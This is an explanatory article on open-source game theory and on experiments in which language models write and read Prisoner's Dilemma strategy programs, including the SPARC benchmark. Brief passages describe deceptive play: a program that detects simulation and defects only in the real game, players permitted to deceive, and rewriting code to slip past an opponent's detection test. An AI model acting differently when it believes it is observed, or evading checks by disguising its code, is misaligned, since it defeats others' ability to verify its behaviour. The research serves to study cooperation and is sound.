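# Do large language models cooperate in open-source games, where they can read and write code about each other?

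## What is an open-source game, and how can visible code make cooperation rational?

In an open-source game, each player submits a computer program instead of a move. Each program receives the other players' source code and then chooses its player's moves in an ordinary game, called the base game. Economists, logicians and computer scientists have written about such games since the 1980s, chiefly because visible code can make cooperation stable where players who choose their moves without seeing each other's code would have no reason to cooperate. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now read and write such programs, and researchers have begun to run open-source games with them as players. The earlier theory mostly concerns small hand-written programs.

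### The Prisoner's Dilemma, once and repeated

Almost all of this work uses the Prisoner's Dilemma as its base game. Two players each choose, without knowing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or to defect. A common set of payoffs is 5, 3, 1 and 0:

| Payoff to the row player | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperates** | 3 | 0 |
| **Defects** | 5 | 1 |

If the other player cooperates, defection earns 5 and cooperation earns 3. If the other player defects, defection earns 1 and cooperation earns 0. Defection earns more either way, so game theorists say it dominates cooperation. Two players who follow this reasoning earn 1 each, although they would have earned 3 each if both had cooperated. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing their own choice alone.

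Cooperation can be rational in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, where the same two players meet for several rounds and can respond to each other's earlier moves. The best-known strategy is Tit-for-Tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Suppose that after each round another follows with probability w. A player who always defects against Tit-for-Tat earns 5 points in the first round and 1 in every later round, which is no better than steady cooperation if w is at least 1/2. A player who defects once and then returns to cooperating gains 2 points in that round (5 instead of 3) but loses 3 in the next, if there is one, when Tit-for-Tat retaliates (0 instead of 3). This deviation has no expected gain only if 3w is at least 2. Two Tit-for-Tat players are therefore in equilibrium when w is at least 2/3.

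The argument depends on there always being a possible next round. Suppose both players know that the game lasts exactly ten rounds. Tit-for-Tat against itself earns each player 30, but a player who cooperates with Tit-for-Tat for nine rounds and defects in the tenth earns 32, because the opponent has no later round in which to retaliate. Both players can see this, so both expect defection in round ten whatever happens before it. Nothing done in round nine can then affect round ten, so they defect in round nine too, and the same reasoning works backwards to round one. This conclusion requires each player to be confident that the other will reason the same way at every step, which is a strong assumption. But if the players are fully rational and know this about each other, a known last round removes the cooperative equilibrium.

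Cooperation can be rational in an open-source game even without a next round, because the opponent's program can find a planned defection in a player's code and respond to it in the same round.

### Choosing a program instead of a move

Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the equilibrium concept for these games in 2004, under the name program equilibrium. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, restate his definition in a compact form. Let Σ be a set of programs, each of which halts and returns a move when it receives the code of any program in the set. Write run(π, π′) for the move that program π returns when its input is the code of π′. If the players submit π₁ and π₂, player 1 receives the base-game payoff for the pair of moves

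run(π₁, π₂), run(π₂, π₁),

and likewise for player 2. Call player i's payoff Uᵢ(π₁, π₂). The pair (π₁\*, π₂\*) is a program equilibrium if U₁(π₁\*, π₂\*) ≥ U₁(π, π₂\*) for every program π in Σ, and the matching condition holds for player 2. In words, neither player can gain by submitting a different program while the other keeps theirs. It is the ordinary Nash equilibrium, applied to the choice of programs.

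The definition makes the strong assumptions that the code a program reads is the code that runs, and that no player can swap programs after the exchange. Players also choose their programs without seeing each other's. Only the submitted programs read the opponent's current code, and they do so at run time. Players therefore commit to their programs as well as disclosing them, and the theory requires both.

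Under those assumptions, the dominance argument no longer applies, because it depends on the other player's move staying fixed when 5 is compared with 3. In an open-source game, a player who switches programs also changes the input to the opponent's program, which may change the opponent's move. Whether defection is the better choice then depends on how the opponent's program responds to code that defects, and theorists have worked out several kinds of response.

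### Exact match

The simplest such program cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. R. Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988 both described this program, and Tennenholtz later used it to show that cooperation can be a program equilibrium. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls it CliqueBot because it cooperates only within a clique of copies. The program needs its own source code to make the comparison. Either the rules supply a copy or the program reconstructs its own text, as programs called quines do.

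Two CliqueBots cooperate and earn 3 each. If one player submits a different program, the CliqueBot defects, and that player earns 1 by defecting or 0 by cooperating. Switching therefore lowers that player's payoff by at least 2 points, so two CliqueBots form a program equilibrium in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

A program that cooperates only with identical code is fragile. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that an irrelevant change, even an added comment, can turn cooperation into defection. If two people want to cooperate but write the same rule slightly differently, their programs both defect and they get 1 point each. A programmer could add a list of acceptable alternatives, but somebody has to write that list beforehand, and Barasz and colleagues object that this leaves all the real reasoning outside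 the program. Exact matching works for players who have already agreed on a text, but players who write independently need a program that responds to what the other program does, regardless of how it is written.

### Proof search and Löb's theorem

Barasz and colleagues study FairBot, a program that searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if such a proof exists and defects otherwise. Proofs about programs are possible because one can encode a program's text as a number, which turns a claim about the program's output into a claim about arithmetic. FairBot's proofs start from Peano Arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers.

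FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, because it can prove that the program will cooperate. It defects against a program that always defects, because no such proof exists. As long as the axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never gets the payoff of 0 that comes from cooperating with a defector. Barasz and colleagues call this property unexploitability.

It is harder to work out what FairBot does against a copy of itself. Each copy cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other cooperates, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 settles which one happens. By Löb's theorem, if the axioms can prove "if □P, then P", where □P means "a proof of P exists", they can also prove P itself. The axioms can therefore prove "if □P, then P" only for statements they already prove, though one might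 expect them to prove it for every P.

Applied to FairBot, the argument is short:

1. Let P be the statement "FairBot cooperates with its copy".
2. Suppose a proof of P exists. FairBot's search finds it, and the code then returns "cooperate". So if □P, then P.
3. Step 2 used only the text of the program, so the same reasoning works inside Peano Arithmetic, which therefore proves "if □P, then P".
4. By Löb's theorem, Peano Arithmetic proves P. That proof is exactly what both copies are searching for, and both cooperate.

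Step 4 is the most puzzling step, but the reason the theorem holds can be explained. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, sketch the standard proof, which uses a self-referential sentence Ψ: "if Ψ is provable, the programs cooperate". Suppose Ψ were provable. Then the axioms would prove both Ψ and that Ψ is provable, and together these would prove that the programs cooperate. A proof of cooperation makes these programs cooperate. So if Ψ is provable, the programs cooperate. This conclusion is Ψ itself, so the reasoning is a proof of Ψ. Ψ is therefore provable, and the programs cooperate. This one self-referential sentence replaces the infinite regress of "A proves that B proves that A proves".

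Two FairBots cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages, whereas two CliqueBots would not. Barasz and colleagues show this by repeating the argument for two differently written FairBots. Let A be "the first cooperates with the second" and B be "the second cooperates with the first". From the code, □A implies B and □B implies A. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of each part, so it would make both programs cooperate. Since the provability of "A and B" would make it true, Löb's theorem applies again, and both programs cooperate.

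A pair of FairBots is also a program equilibrium. FairBot cooperates only with opponents that cooperate with it, so a player who switches to another program can't get the 5 for defecting against a cooperator. The most that player can get is the 3 both players already have.

FairBot can't be run as a program in its original form, because no algorithm can decide in general whether a statement has a proof. Critch fixed this with a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. The revised program, DUPOC(k), short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", searches all proofs of at most k characters. For large enough k, two copies still cooperate. This result seems to surprise most people. Over several talks, Critch, Dennis and Russell asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what the two copies would do. After about five minutes of discussion in small groups, around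 95% guessed that the searches would find no proof and the programs would defect.

DUPOC may be impractical to run. In the pseudocode of Critch and colleagues, it searches for a proof by trying every string in alphabetical order, which takes time exponential in the length of the proof. They point out that the order does not matter to the theorem, and that a search that happened to begin with the right proof would finish almost at once, but somebody would then have to know the right proof. They conjecture that a DUPOC that runs on an ordinary computer is feasible, but list it as an open problem. DUPOC also cooperates only if it can verify its opponent's cooperation with a proof of at most k characters, so it defects against a program that would cooperate but whose code is too tangled to analyse.

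FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally, earning 3 when it could have earned 5. Not everyone will count this as a fault, but the game theorist Ken Binmore argued in the 1980s that rational play must include the capacity to exploit bad play. Barasz and colleagues take a similar view of this case and construct PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. An unconditional cooperator fails that test. FairBot passes it, so PrudentBot and FairBot cooperate. To prove that a FairBot-like opponent would defect, PrudentBot must prove that the opponent's proof search fails, which requires a stronger set of axioms. Duclaux and colleagues build a PrudentBot with limited proof length and find that the outcome when two copies play each other depends on an unsolved question about how long certain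 proofs must be.

### Simulation with a chance of stopping

A program can also predict its opponent's move by running the opponent's code. But if each program begins by running the other, neither ever finishes. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) avoids this with a program usually called ε-grounded FairBot. With a small probability ε, it cooperates without running the opponent's code. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent's program playing against it and copies the opponent's move.

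When two of these programs meet, one simulates the other, which may simulate the first in turn, but each call has probability e of ending the chain. The chain lasts 1/e calls on average. With e = 0.1 that is ten calls, and only about one chain in 200 runs past fifty. The last call returns "cooperate", and each earlier call copies that answer, so the two programs always cooperate. Oesterheld likens the program to Tit-for-Tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Here a simulation takes the place of the previous round.

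How large may e be? Take the payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0 and a deviator that cooperates with probability p when it faces a grounded FairBot. The FairBot then cooperates with probability q = e + (1 − e)p. Its simulation and the real game use separate random draws, so the deviator's expected payoff is

3pq + 5(1 − p)q + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 1 + 4e + (3 − 5e)p − (1 − e)p².

A constant defector has p = 0 and earns 1 + 4e, which exceeds the cooperative payoff of 3 only when e is above 1/2. But a deviator with p between 0 and 1 can sometimes earn more than a constant defector, because the payoff curve is concave in p and can peak between those values. The curve's slope at p = 1 is 1 − 3e. Full cooperation is a best response only if that slope is not negative, which means that e is at most 1/3.

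| e | Constant defector earns | Best p for a deviator | Payoff at that p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.40 | 1 | 3.00 |
| 1/3 | 2.33 | 1 | 3.00 |
| 0.4 | 2.60 | 0.83 | 3.02 |
| 0.5 | 3.00 | 0.50 | 3.13 |
| 0.6 | 3.40 | 0 | 3.40 |

At e = 0.4 a constant defector does worse than a cooperator, yet a program that defects about one time in six does slightly better. A program with a small chance of defecting gains 2 points if it defects in the real game and loses 3 if it defects in the simulation, but the FairBot runs the simulation only with probability 1 − e. Occasional defection therefore gives no advantage if 3(1 − e) is at least 2, which is the Tit-for-Tat condition with 1 − e in place of w, the chance of another round. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, note that Oesterheld proved a general correspondence between such programs and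 repeated games.

The bound on e depends on the payoffs. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) allows e up to 2/3, but for payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, where a defection gains only 1 point. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, even a constant defector could exploit a program that used e = 2/3.

Grounded simulation is far easier to write than a proof search, and Cooper and colleagues consider it the more practical approach, but it has drawbacks. The program earns 1 − e instead of 1 against a program that always defects, because it sometimes cooperates and gets nothing in return. A smaller e reduces that loss but lengthens the chain of simulations. With three players, each call may start two more, for an average of 2 − 2e, so the number of simulations tends to grow if e is below 1/2. The calculation also assumes that the deviator behaves the same way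 in simulation as in the actual game. This holds in the formal model, because the deviator receives the same input both times. In real software, a program that could detect a simulation might cooperate there, defect in the actual game, and earn 5 every time.

A player who submits a grounded FairBot can achieve mutual cooperation even if the opponent has chosen a different method. Oesterheld's 2022 note proves that grounded FairBot and DUPOC cooperate with each other. The proof again uses Löb's theorem. Grounded FairBot copies whatever DUPOC does, so if a proof exists that the FairBot cooperates, DUPOC cooperates, and then the FairBot does too. PrudentBot and these two programs also cooperate with each other if PrudentBot's test tolerates the occasional cooperation with a constant defector that the grounding causes. CliqueBot cooperates with none of them. Conditional cooperators, programs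 that cooperate only with opponents they predict will cooperate in return, can therefore cooperate with one another despite quite different designs, at least when their authors have built them to exact specifications.

### Generous defaults can backfire

Whereas DUPOC defects by default, a more generous program that Critch and colleagues call CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection") cooperates by default. CUPOD(k) looks for a proof of at most k characters that the opponent will defect against it, defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. It can never exploit an opponent, because it defects only against programs that do defect against it. CUPOD(10) cooperates even with a program that always defects, because the proof of defection doesn't fit in ten characters. With a limit of a billion characters, CUPOD finds the proof and defects.

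Surprisingly, two copies of CUPOD defect against each other for large k. The argument is the same as for DUPOC, with cooperation and defection swapped. Let P be the statement "CUPOD defects against its copy". If a proof of P exists, CUPOD finds it and defects, so P is true. By the bounded version of Löb's theorem, a proof of P does exist, so both programs find it and defect. CUPOD therefore earns 1 against itself while DUPOC earns 3, even though CUPOD cooperates by default and DUPOC defects by default. The outcomes differ because DUPOC acts on proofs of cooperation, which makes cooperation self-fulfilling, and CUPOD does the same for defection.

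Even specialists can misjudge how these programs behave. Critch and colleagues also define a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". In an exercise marked easy, they state that it cooperates with an unconditional cooperator, but Duclaux and colleagues prove that, for large enough k, it defects against every opponent. An "if" statement is true whenever its first half is false. If the program found a proof, it would defect, which would make "I cooperate" false and the whole statement true, whoever the opponent is. Löb's theorem then implies that such a proof exists.

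In 2022, it was still an open question what happens when DUPOC plays CUPOD. Critch and colleagues conjectured that DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates. They explained that an argument from symmetry fails because, although the two programs are mirror images, the proof checker inside them does not treat the two moves as interchangeable. Duclaux and colleagues resolve the question for one concrete proof system, which they designed to make the moves interchangeable. Their system adds to Peano Arithmetic a symbol for each move and an axiom that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without fixing which. Swapping the two symbols throughout any valid proof therefore gives another valid proof of the same length.

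DUPOC searches for a proof that CUPOD cooperates with it, while CUPOD searches for a proof that DUPOC defects against it. These statements are mirror images, so within k characters either both proofs exist or neither does. If both existed, DUPOC would cooperate and CUPOD would defect. DUPOC would then have found a proof of something false, which is impossible in a system that proves only truths. So neither proof exists, and both programs fall back on their defaults. For every value of k, DUPOC defects and earns 5, while CUPOD cooperates and earns 0.

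Language-model agents wrote most of the formal version of this proof in Lean, where a small trusted program checks every step, so the theorem's correctness does not depend on the agents. The theorem covers fewer proof systems than the conjecture, which Critch and colleagues stated for any proof system that meets a few efficiency conditions. The argument fails in a system that assigns fixed and different numbers to the two moves, because a proof and its mirror image may then differ in length.

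### Mutual defection remains an equilibrium

All of these constructions show that cooperative equilibria exist, but mutual defection remains an equilibrium too. If the opponent submits a program that always defects, no choice of program can change its move, and a player can earn at most 1, by defecting too. Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that every equilibrium of the base game in which the players do not randomise survives in the open-source game as a set of programs that ignore their input.

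This equilibrium is weaker than it was in the base game, where a player who departed from mutual defection lost a point. A player who submits DUPOC against a constant defector still earns 1, the same as by defecting. Switching to DUPOC raises the player's payoff only if the opponent has also offered to cooperate conditionally. Against an unconditional cooperator, it lowers the payoff, because DUPOC earns 3 where a constant defector earns 5. If a player expects to meet only these three programs, DUPOC is the better submission exactly when the player thinks another DUPOC is more likely than an unconditional cooperator.

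So each player's choice depends on what it believes about the other, and the definition of equilibrium does not specify those beliefs. To predict which equilibrium players will reach, theorists can add an assumption, such as replicator dynamics, in which programs that earn more than the population average become more common, or they can vary how much of the opponent's code each program sees. Without a change of this kind, the theory allows cooperation between players who can read each other's code but does not predict it.

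## Can language models predict what a strategy program will do?

The programs described so far read each other by comparing text, searching for proofs or running simulations. A language model reads code more as a programmer does, and it can respond sensibly to another player's program only if it can work out what that program will do. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) built a benchmark for this skill, SPARC (Strategic Program Analysis for Reciprocal Cooperation), and then had models play open-source games. They conclude that language models "can understand strategic code", which is a broader claim than their results support. The best models they tested could usually tell whether a program would keep cooperating with a player who always cooperates, but a player in an open-source game needs to know a good deal more than that.

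### How SPARC works

The programs in SPARC come from the Axelrod Python library, a public collection of strategies for the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma. The library is named after Robert Axelrod, who in 1980 invited people to submit such strategies as programs for a tournament (*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, 2025). Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner use 239 of the library's programs, which range from 23 to 278 lines and average 76. Of these, 154 are deterministic, meaning they always make the same move after the same history. The other 85 are stochastic and sometimes choose at random.

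A model reads each program's source code and predicts whether the program will cooperate in all ten rounds if its opponent does. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner determine the correct answer by running the program against an opponent that always cooperates. A model that checks only the first move will get some programs wrong, such as one that cooperates six times and then defects.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner prompt the models in two ways. With zero-shot prompting, the model must reply "yes" or "no" immediately. With chain-of-thought prompting, it first writes out its reasoning step by step, and a second prompt asks for the one-word answer. Two of the twelve models, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, receive only the zero-shot prompt because they are reasoning models, which already work through a problem at length before answering.

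Names in the code could give the answer away. A model hardly needs to read a program whose class name is "Cooperator". Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner therefore test each model on three versions of every program:

- The original version keeps all names and comments.
- The masked version has no comments or built-in documentation, and generic labels replace the class names.
- The obfuscated version goes further and replaces the names of all classes, functions, variables and parameters with meaningless strings.

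The order of operations is the same in all three versions, so the correct answer is too. For the obfuscated version, the prompt also warns the model that the names are meaningless and that it should follow the program's logic.

### What the models scored

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for six of the twelve models.

| Model and prompt | Original | Masked | Obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|
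| o4-mini, zero-shot | 87.6 | 88.0 | 84.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1, zero-shot | 82.6 | 84.2 | 83.4 |
| Kimi K2, chain of thought | 86.7 | 85.9 | 83.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3, chain of thought | 86.3 | 87.6 | 81.7 |
| GPT-4.1, chain of thought | 85.1 | 85.1 | 83.8 |
| Mistral Small, chain of thought | 79.7 | 80.1 | 73.9 |
| Mistral Small, zero-shot | 40.2 | 47.3 | 41.5 |

OpenAI's o4-mini has the highest score on every version, but the leading models are close together. With about 240 programs, a score near 87% has a margin of error of roughly 4 points either way, so the order of the top few means little. Kimi K2 deserves attention because Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner later used it as the player in their main games. (The number of programs is itself slightly uncertain. A score of 87.6% fits 211 correct answers out of 241, and no whole number out of 239 gives that percentage. The difference is too small to affect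 any conclusion here.)

Chain-of-thought prompting helped all ten models that were tested with and without it. Their average score on the original code rose from 64.7% to 82.5%. Mistral Small's score almost doubled, while DeepSeek-V3, which already scored 81.7% without written reasoning, gained less than 5 points. Written reasoning probably helps because following a program through ten rounds requires keeping track of a growing history and several changing variables, which a model can't write down in a one-word reply.

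Even the model with the best score, which misreads 12.4% of programs, would read ten new programs in a row correctly only about 27% of the time if its errors were independent. This is only a rough guide to play, because the programs that models write for each other may be easier or harder to read than those in the library.

### How well could a model do without reading?

A model can get a respectable score without reading any code if it always answers "yes" and most of the programs cooperate, or if it always answers "no" and most of them defect at some point. Other scores should be compared with the better of these two constant answers, but Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner do not report how many of their programs cooperate.

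Always giving whichever of the two answers is more often correct would score at least 50%. Eight of the zero-shot scores are below that, including all three for Mistral Small and all three for GPT-4o mini.

Mistral Small's 40.2% also hints at where the floor lies. Suppose that its one-word answers had nothing to do with the programs. Let s be the share of programs that cooperate and q the share to which the model answers "yes". Its expected score is then

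qs + (1 − q)(1 − s),

which always lies between s and 1 − s. A score of 40.2% is possible, apart from chance variation, only if the rarer answer is right for at most about 40% of programs, which puts the floor at about 60% or higher. But this assumes that the model was merely leaning towards one answer. If it was misreading programs in some systematic way, the inference fails.

How impressive the scores look depends heavily on the floor, which is the accuracy of the better constant answer. On the original code, o4-mini avoids 75% of the errors that constant answer would make if the floor is 50%, 69% if it is 60%, and 59% if it is 70%. In all three cases, o4-mini is clearly using information from the code. The doubling of Mistral Small's score is harder to interpret. Reversing all its zero-shot answers would have given 59.8%, so some of its gain from written reasoning may have come from no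 longer defaulting to the wrong answer. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had to run every program to produce the labels, so they could settle the matter by publishing the floor.

### Random programs and uncertain labels

Models did significantly worse on stochastic programs than on deterministic ones. This may be partly because they have difficulty reasoning about chance, but some of the apparent errors may come from the labels.

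Extort-2, one of the library's stochastic strategies, shows how a label can depend on chance. *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Knight, Harper and colleagues, 2019) reports that after a round in which both players cooperated, Extort-2 cooperates again with probability 8/9. If it opens with cooperation against a constant cooperator, the chance that it also cooperates in the next nine rounds is (8/9)⁹, or about 35%, so a single run will produce the label "yes" about one time in three. A model that understands the program perfectly should answer "no", but it will be marked wrong whenever the run produces a "yes". Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner do not mention running the stochastic programs more than once.

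Many stochastic programs don't have this problem. An anonymous entry in Axelrod's first tournament cooperates with 30% probability on each of its first ten moves, according to the Axelrod Python library's *Running Axelrod's First Tournament*. It has about six chances in a million of cooperating ten times in a row, so "no" is a safe answer. Generous Tit-for-Tat, which sometimes forgives a defection, uses chance only after the opponent defects. A constant cooperator never defects, so the answer is always "yes". A model could still get this wrong by overlooking that the program never reaches its call to a random-number generator.

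Accuracy on programs like these two would be a much better measure of how well models read code than overall accuracy on stochastic programs. For programs like Extort-2, a fairer test would be to run the program many times and compare the model's probability estimate with the observed frequency.

### Different programs with the same label

Even with perfect labels, SPARC would leave out an important part of strategic behaviour. Here are two short programs for the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which "C" means cooperate and "D" means defect:

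```python
def always_cooperate(my_history, opp_history):
    return "C"

def tit_for_tat(my_history, opp_history):
    if opp_history and opp_history[-1] == "D":
        return "D"
    return "C"
```

Against an opponent that cooperates in every round, both programs return "C" ten times. The correct SPARC answer is "yes" for both, so a model can get full marks without noticing the two lines that make them different. But a player needs those lines to decide whether to cooperate. Over ten rounds, a constant defector earns 50 points against the first program and 14 against the second, while a constant cooperator earns 30 against either. A payoff-maximizing player should therefore defect against the first program, but against the second it does far better to cooperate throughout than to defect throughout.

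This is a general problem with the question. A deterministic strategy that responds only to the previous round consists of five choices: an opening move and a reply to each of the four possible outcomes of that round. There are 32 such strategies. A strategy gets a "yes" if it opens with cooperation and cooperates again after mutual cooperation. The other three replies don't affect the label, because they apply only after someone has defected. Eight of the 32 strategies therefore get a "yes". Four of those eight cooperate again after the opponent defects against them, so a constant defector scores 5 points against them in every round. The other four defect in the next round. A model could label all 32 strategies correctly without being able to tell which of the eight it could exploit.

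Knight and colleagues had the same problem when they tried to infer strategies from records of play. They point out that a match against a player that always cooperates never reaches some of the situations they need to observe, and they fill the gaps with an estimate.

The "no" label also covers very different programs. A version of Tit-for-Tat that defects in the first round gets the same label as a program that always defects, yet a player who cooperates throughout earns 27 points against the first and nothing against the second.

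Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner argue from the scores that code can support coordination, because an agent that reliably recognises a conditional cooperator can decide to reciprocate. This may be true, but no question in SPARC requires a model to recognise one. Adding a second opponent that always defects would help a great deal, since it would distinguish the two programs above. The library could easily supply many more such questions. Pairing each of the 239 programs with every program in the set, including itself, gives 57,121 combinations, and SPARC uses only one opponent per program.

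### Programs that read code

In an open-source game, the opponent's program may itself read code, but SPARC does not test whether models can predict what such a program will do. Strategies in the Axelrod Python library normally respond to the history of moves, with a few exceptions such as Mind Reader, which looks ahead to what its opponent will do. A note in the library's *Source code for axelrod.strategies.mindreader* warns that such players do not follow the standard rules. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner describe no program of this kind in SPARC. Even if they had included one, it would have faced the same constant cooperator every time, so a model would never have had to predict how its behaviour changes with the code it reads.

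The SPARC label would not distinguish the theory's conditional cooperators from programs that always cooperate or always defect. FairBot cooperates with an unconditional cooperator, so its label would be "yes", the same as for a program that anyone can exploit. CliqueBot and PrudentBot defect against an unconditional cooperator, so their label would be "no", the same as for a constant defector, although CliqueBot cooperates with its copies and PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot. A model that acted on these labels would trust the wrong programs and reject some of the right ones.

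A player could also answer the SPARC question without reading the program, by running it for ten rounds, as Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner did to obtain the labels. Reading the code is better than running it when a few trial runs would be uninformative or misleading, for example because the program defects only after a rare sequence of moves or behaves differently when it detects a simulation. SPARC programs may contain such rare branches, but a single run shows all ten rounds that determine the label.

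### Do the models read the programs or recognise them?

The Axelrod Python library's code has been public for years, so the models probably saw much of it in training. Its *Strategy index* describes in plain English what many of the strategies do, and lecture slides from UMBC, a university in Maryland, reprint some of the code. A model might therefore recognise a program and recall how it behaves without working through it.

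Masking class names and comments made very little difference to accuracy. The ten models given chain-of-thought prompts averaged 82.5% on the original code and 82.2% on the masked code. Obfuscation had a larger effect. All ten models lost accuracy, and their average fell to 76.3%, so they made over a third more errors than on the original code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner call the effect minor. That is fair for GPT-4.1, which lost 1.3 points, and for DeepSeek-R1, which was not one of the ten and scored slightly higher on the obfuscated code, but less fair for GPT-4.1 Nano, which lost 13.3 points.

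These results count against the simplest form of recall, in which a model recalls the answer from the name "Tit For Tat". But renaming leaves a program's structure intact, including its constants and the order of its tests, and a short, famous program may be recognisable from its structure alone. Traces of the original names also survived in about 2% of the obfuscated programs, though this could change a score by 2 points at most. The drop in scores isn't clear evidence of recall either, because code with meaningless names is harder for anyone to follow, and the score of a model that had never seen the library might drop just as much.

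The library itself contains some useful evidence, because a few of its programs look alike but behave in opposite ways. In the UMBC slides, the strategy Bully consists of one line:

```python
return C if opponent.history[-1:] == [D] else D
```

Swapping C and D in the two places where Bully's line returns a move turns it into Tit-for-Tat's rule. Bully defects against a cooperator from the start, so its label is "no", while Tit-for-Tat's is "yes". A model that relied on a vague memory of the code's shape would tend to confuse them. Accuracy on pairs like this would be a better test of whether a model reads the code than the overall score is, but Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner do not report results for individual programs. A stronger test would be to make small edits to well-known programs that reverse the correct answer, because a model that recalls the original instead of following the code would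 get the edited version wrong. Newly written programs would also help if they are not just familiar strategies in a new form.

Recall probably doesn't explain most of the scores. The library has many long and obscure programs, the strongest models stay above 80% when every name is removed, and written reasoning would probably help less if models were just remembering answers. But this evidence is indirect, and it is weakest for the short, famous strategies that are most likely to appear in actual play.

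All twelve models date from 2025 or earlier, and nobody appears to have published SPARC results for newer ones. Newer models would probably score higher, but that would not show whether they can tell a conditional cooperator from an exploitable one.

The scores also describe only the language model, which in these games reads the opponent's previous program between rounds. The program it submits reads the opponent's current code, but that program is a short Python function that cannot call the language model. In the Prisoner's Dilemma games, the prompt allows the function to use only basic tools for random numbers, mathematics and text patterns, and Python's code parser. The model's ability to read code therefore affects decisions at run time only to the extent that it can write a program that also reads code.

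## What programs do language models write when their opponent can read them?

In their main experiments, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had a single language model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, play both sides of a repeated open-source game. Each player writes a program, the programs play the base game, and each player sees the results and the other's code before writing again. The players' prompts gave them different objectives, which their programs largely followed. Players told to cooperate mostly wrote defensive programs, while players allowed to deceive made the most attempts at exploitation. It is less clear how much the players learned from each other's code, because much of the evidence comes from another language model that also read the players' private plans.

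### One meta-round, step by step

A match consists of ten meta-rounds, and each meta-round of the Prisoner's Dilemma has ten rounds of play. A typical meta-round goes like this:

1. Each player receives the rules, its objective, the full history of earlier meta-rounds and the program its opponent submitted in the previous one.
2. The player analyses that program and describes a strategy in prose, which the opponent never sees.
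3. A second prompt gives the model this description and asks for a single Python function that implements it.
4. The game software calls both functions in every round. Each function receives the moves so far, its own source code and the opponent's current source code, and returns a move.
5. After the last round, the results and the code go into the prompts for the next meta-round.

In the first meta-round there is no earlier program to analyse, so the players go straight to describing a strategy.

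Three objectives give six possible pairings, including those in which both players have the same objective. With ten runs per pairing, ten meta-rounds per run and two programs per meta-round, each base game produced 1,200 programs. Every program after the first meta-round was written in response to earlier ones, so only the runs are independent observations, and each pairing has only ten.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the prompt gives the number of rounds and meta-rounds. Players therefore know when a defection can no longer provoke retaliation, so cooperation could unravel backward from the last round unless their programs check each other's code for planned defections.

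### Two ways to read the opponent's code

Players in this experiment can use the opponent's code in two ways. The submitted program can inspect the opponent's current code during the game (run-time reading), and the language model can study the opponent's previous program before writing its next one (between-round reading). Program equilibrium depends on run-time reading. With between-round reading, the model sees only a program that its opponent may already have replaced.

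This invented example, which uses the function signature from the experiment, does some run-time reading:

```python
def strategy_function(my_history, opp_history,
                      my_program_code, opponent_program_code):
    if "len(my_history) == 9" in opponent_program_code:
        return "D"
    if opp_history and opp_history[-1] == "D":
        return "D"
    return "C"
```

The first test searches the opponent's code for a check that nine moves have been made, a common way to single out the tenth and final round. If it finds one, the program treats this as a sign that the opponent will defect in that round, and defects from the start. The remaining lines implement Tit-for-Tat.

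Between-round reading lets the opponent's language model see this program after the match and write `len(opp_history) == 9` instead, which has the same effect and passes the test. The new program need not mention `opponent_program_code`, so nobody could tell from its code alone that its author had read the earlier one.

The example also mistakenly defects against a copy of itself in every round, because the phrase it searches for appears in its own test. A program that used Python's code parser could avoid this by distinguishing a comparison from quoted text. The prompts do not mention running the opponent's code, which a simulation-based program such as grounded FairBot would have to do.

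The functions submitted in this study can't consult a language model, so during play they depend on tests that Kimi K2 wrote in advance. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) nevertheless cites the study as an example of programs that send the opponent's source code to an AI agent and act on its summary.

### The Coin Game

The second base game is the Coin Game, in which a red player and a blue player move around a small grid. A player who moves off one edge comes back on the opposite side. There is always one red coin and one blue coin on the grid, and a collected coin immediately reappears at a random location. A player earns 1 point for collecting any coin, but if the coin is the opponent's colour, the opponent loses 2 points. Both players move at the same time, and the game ends after a fixed number of steps.

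A cooperative player takes only coins of its own colour. Suppose each player collects ten coins. If both take only their own colour, each scores 10. If both take whatever is nearest, and half of their coins are the opponent's colour, each gains 10 points and loses 10 in penalties, for a score of 0. Taking either colour is still tempting, because the nearest coin takes fewer moves to reach and the penalty falls entirely on the opponent.

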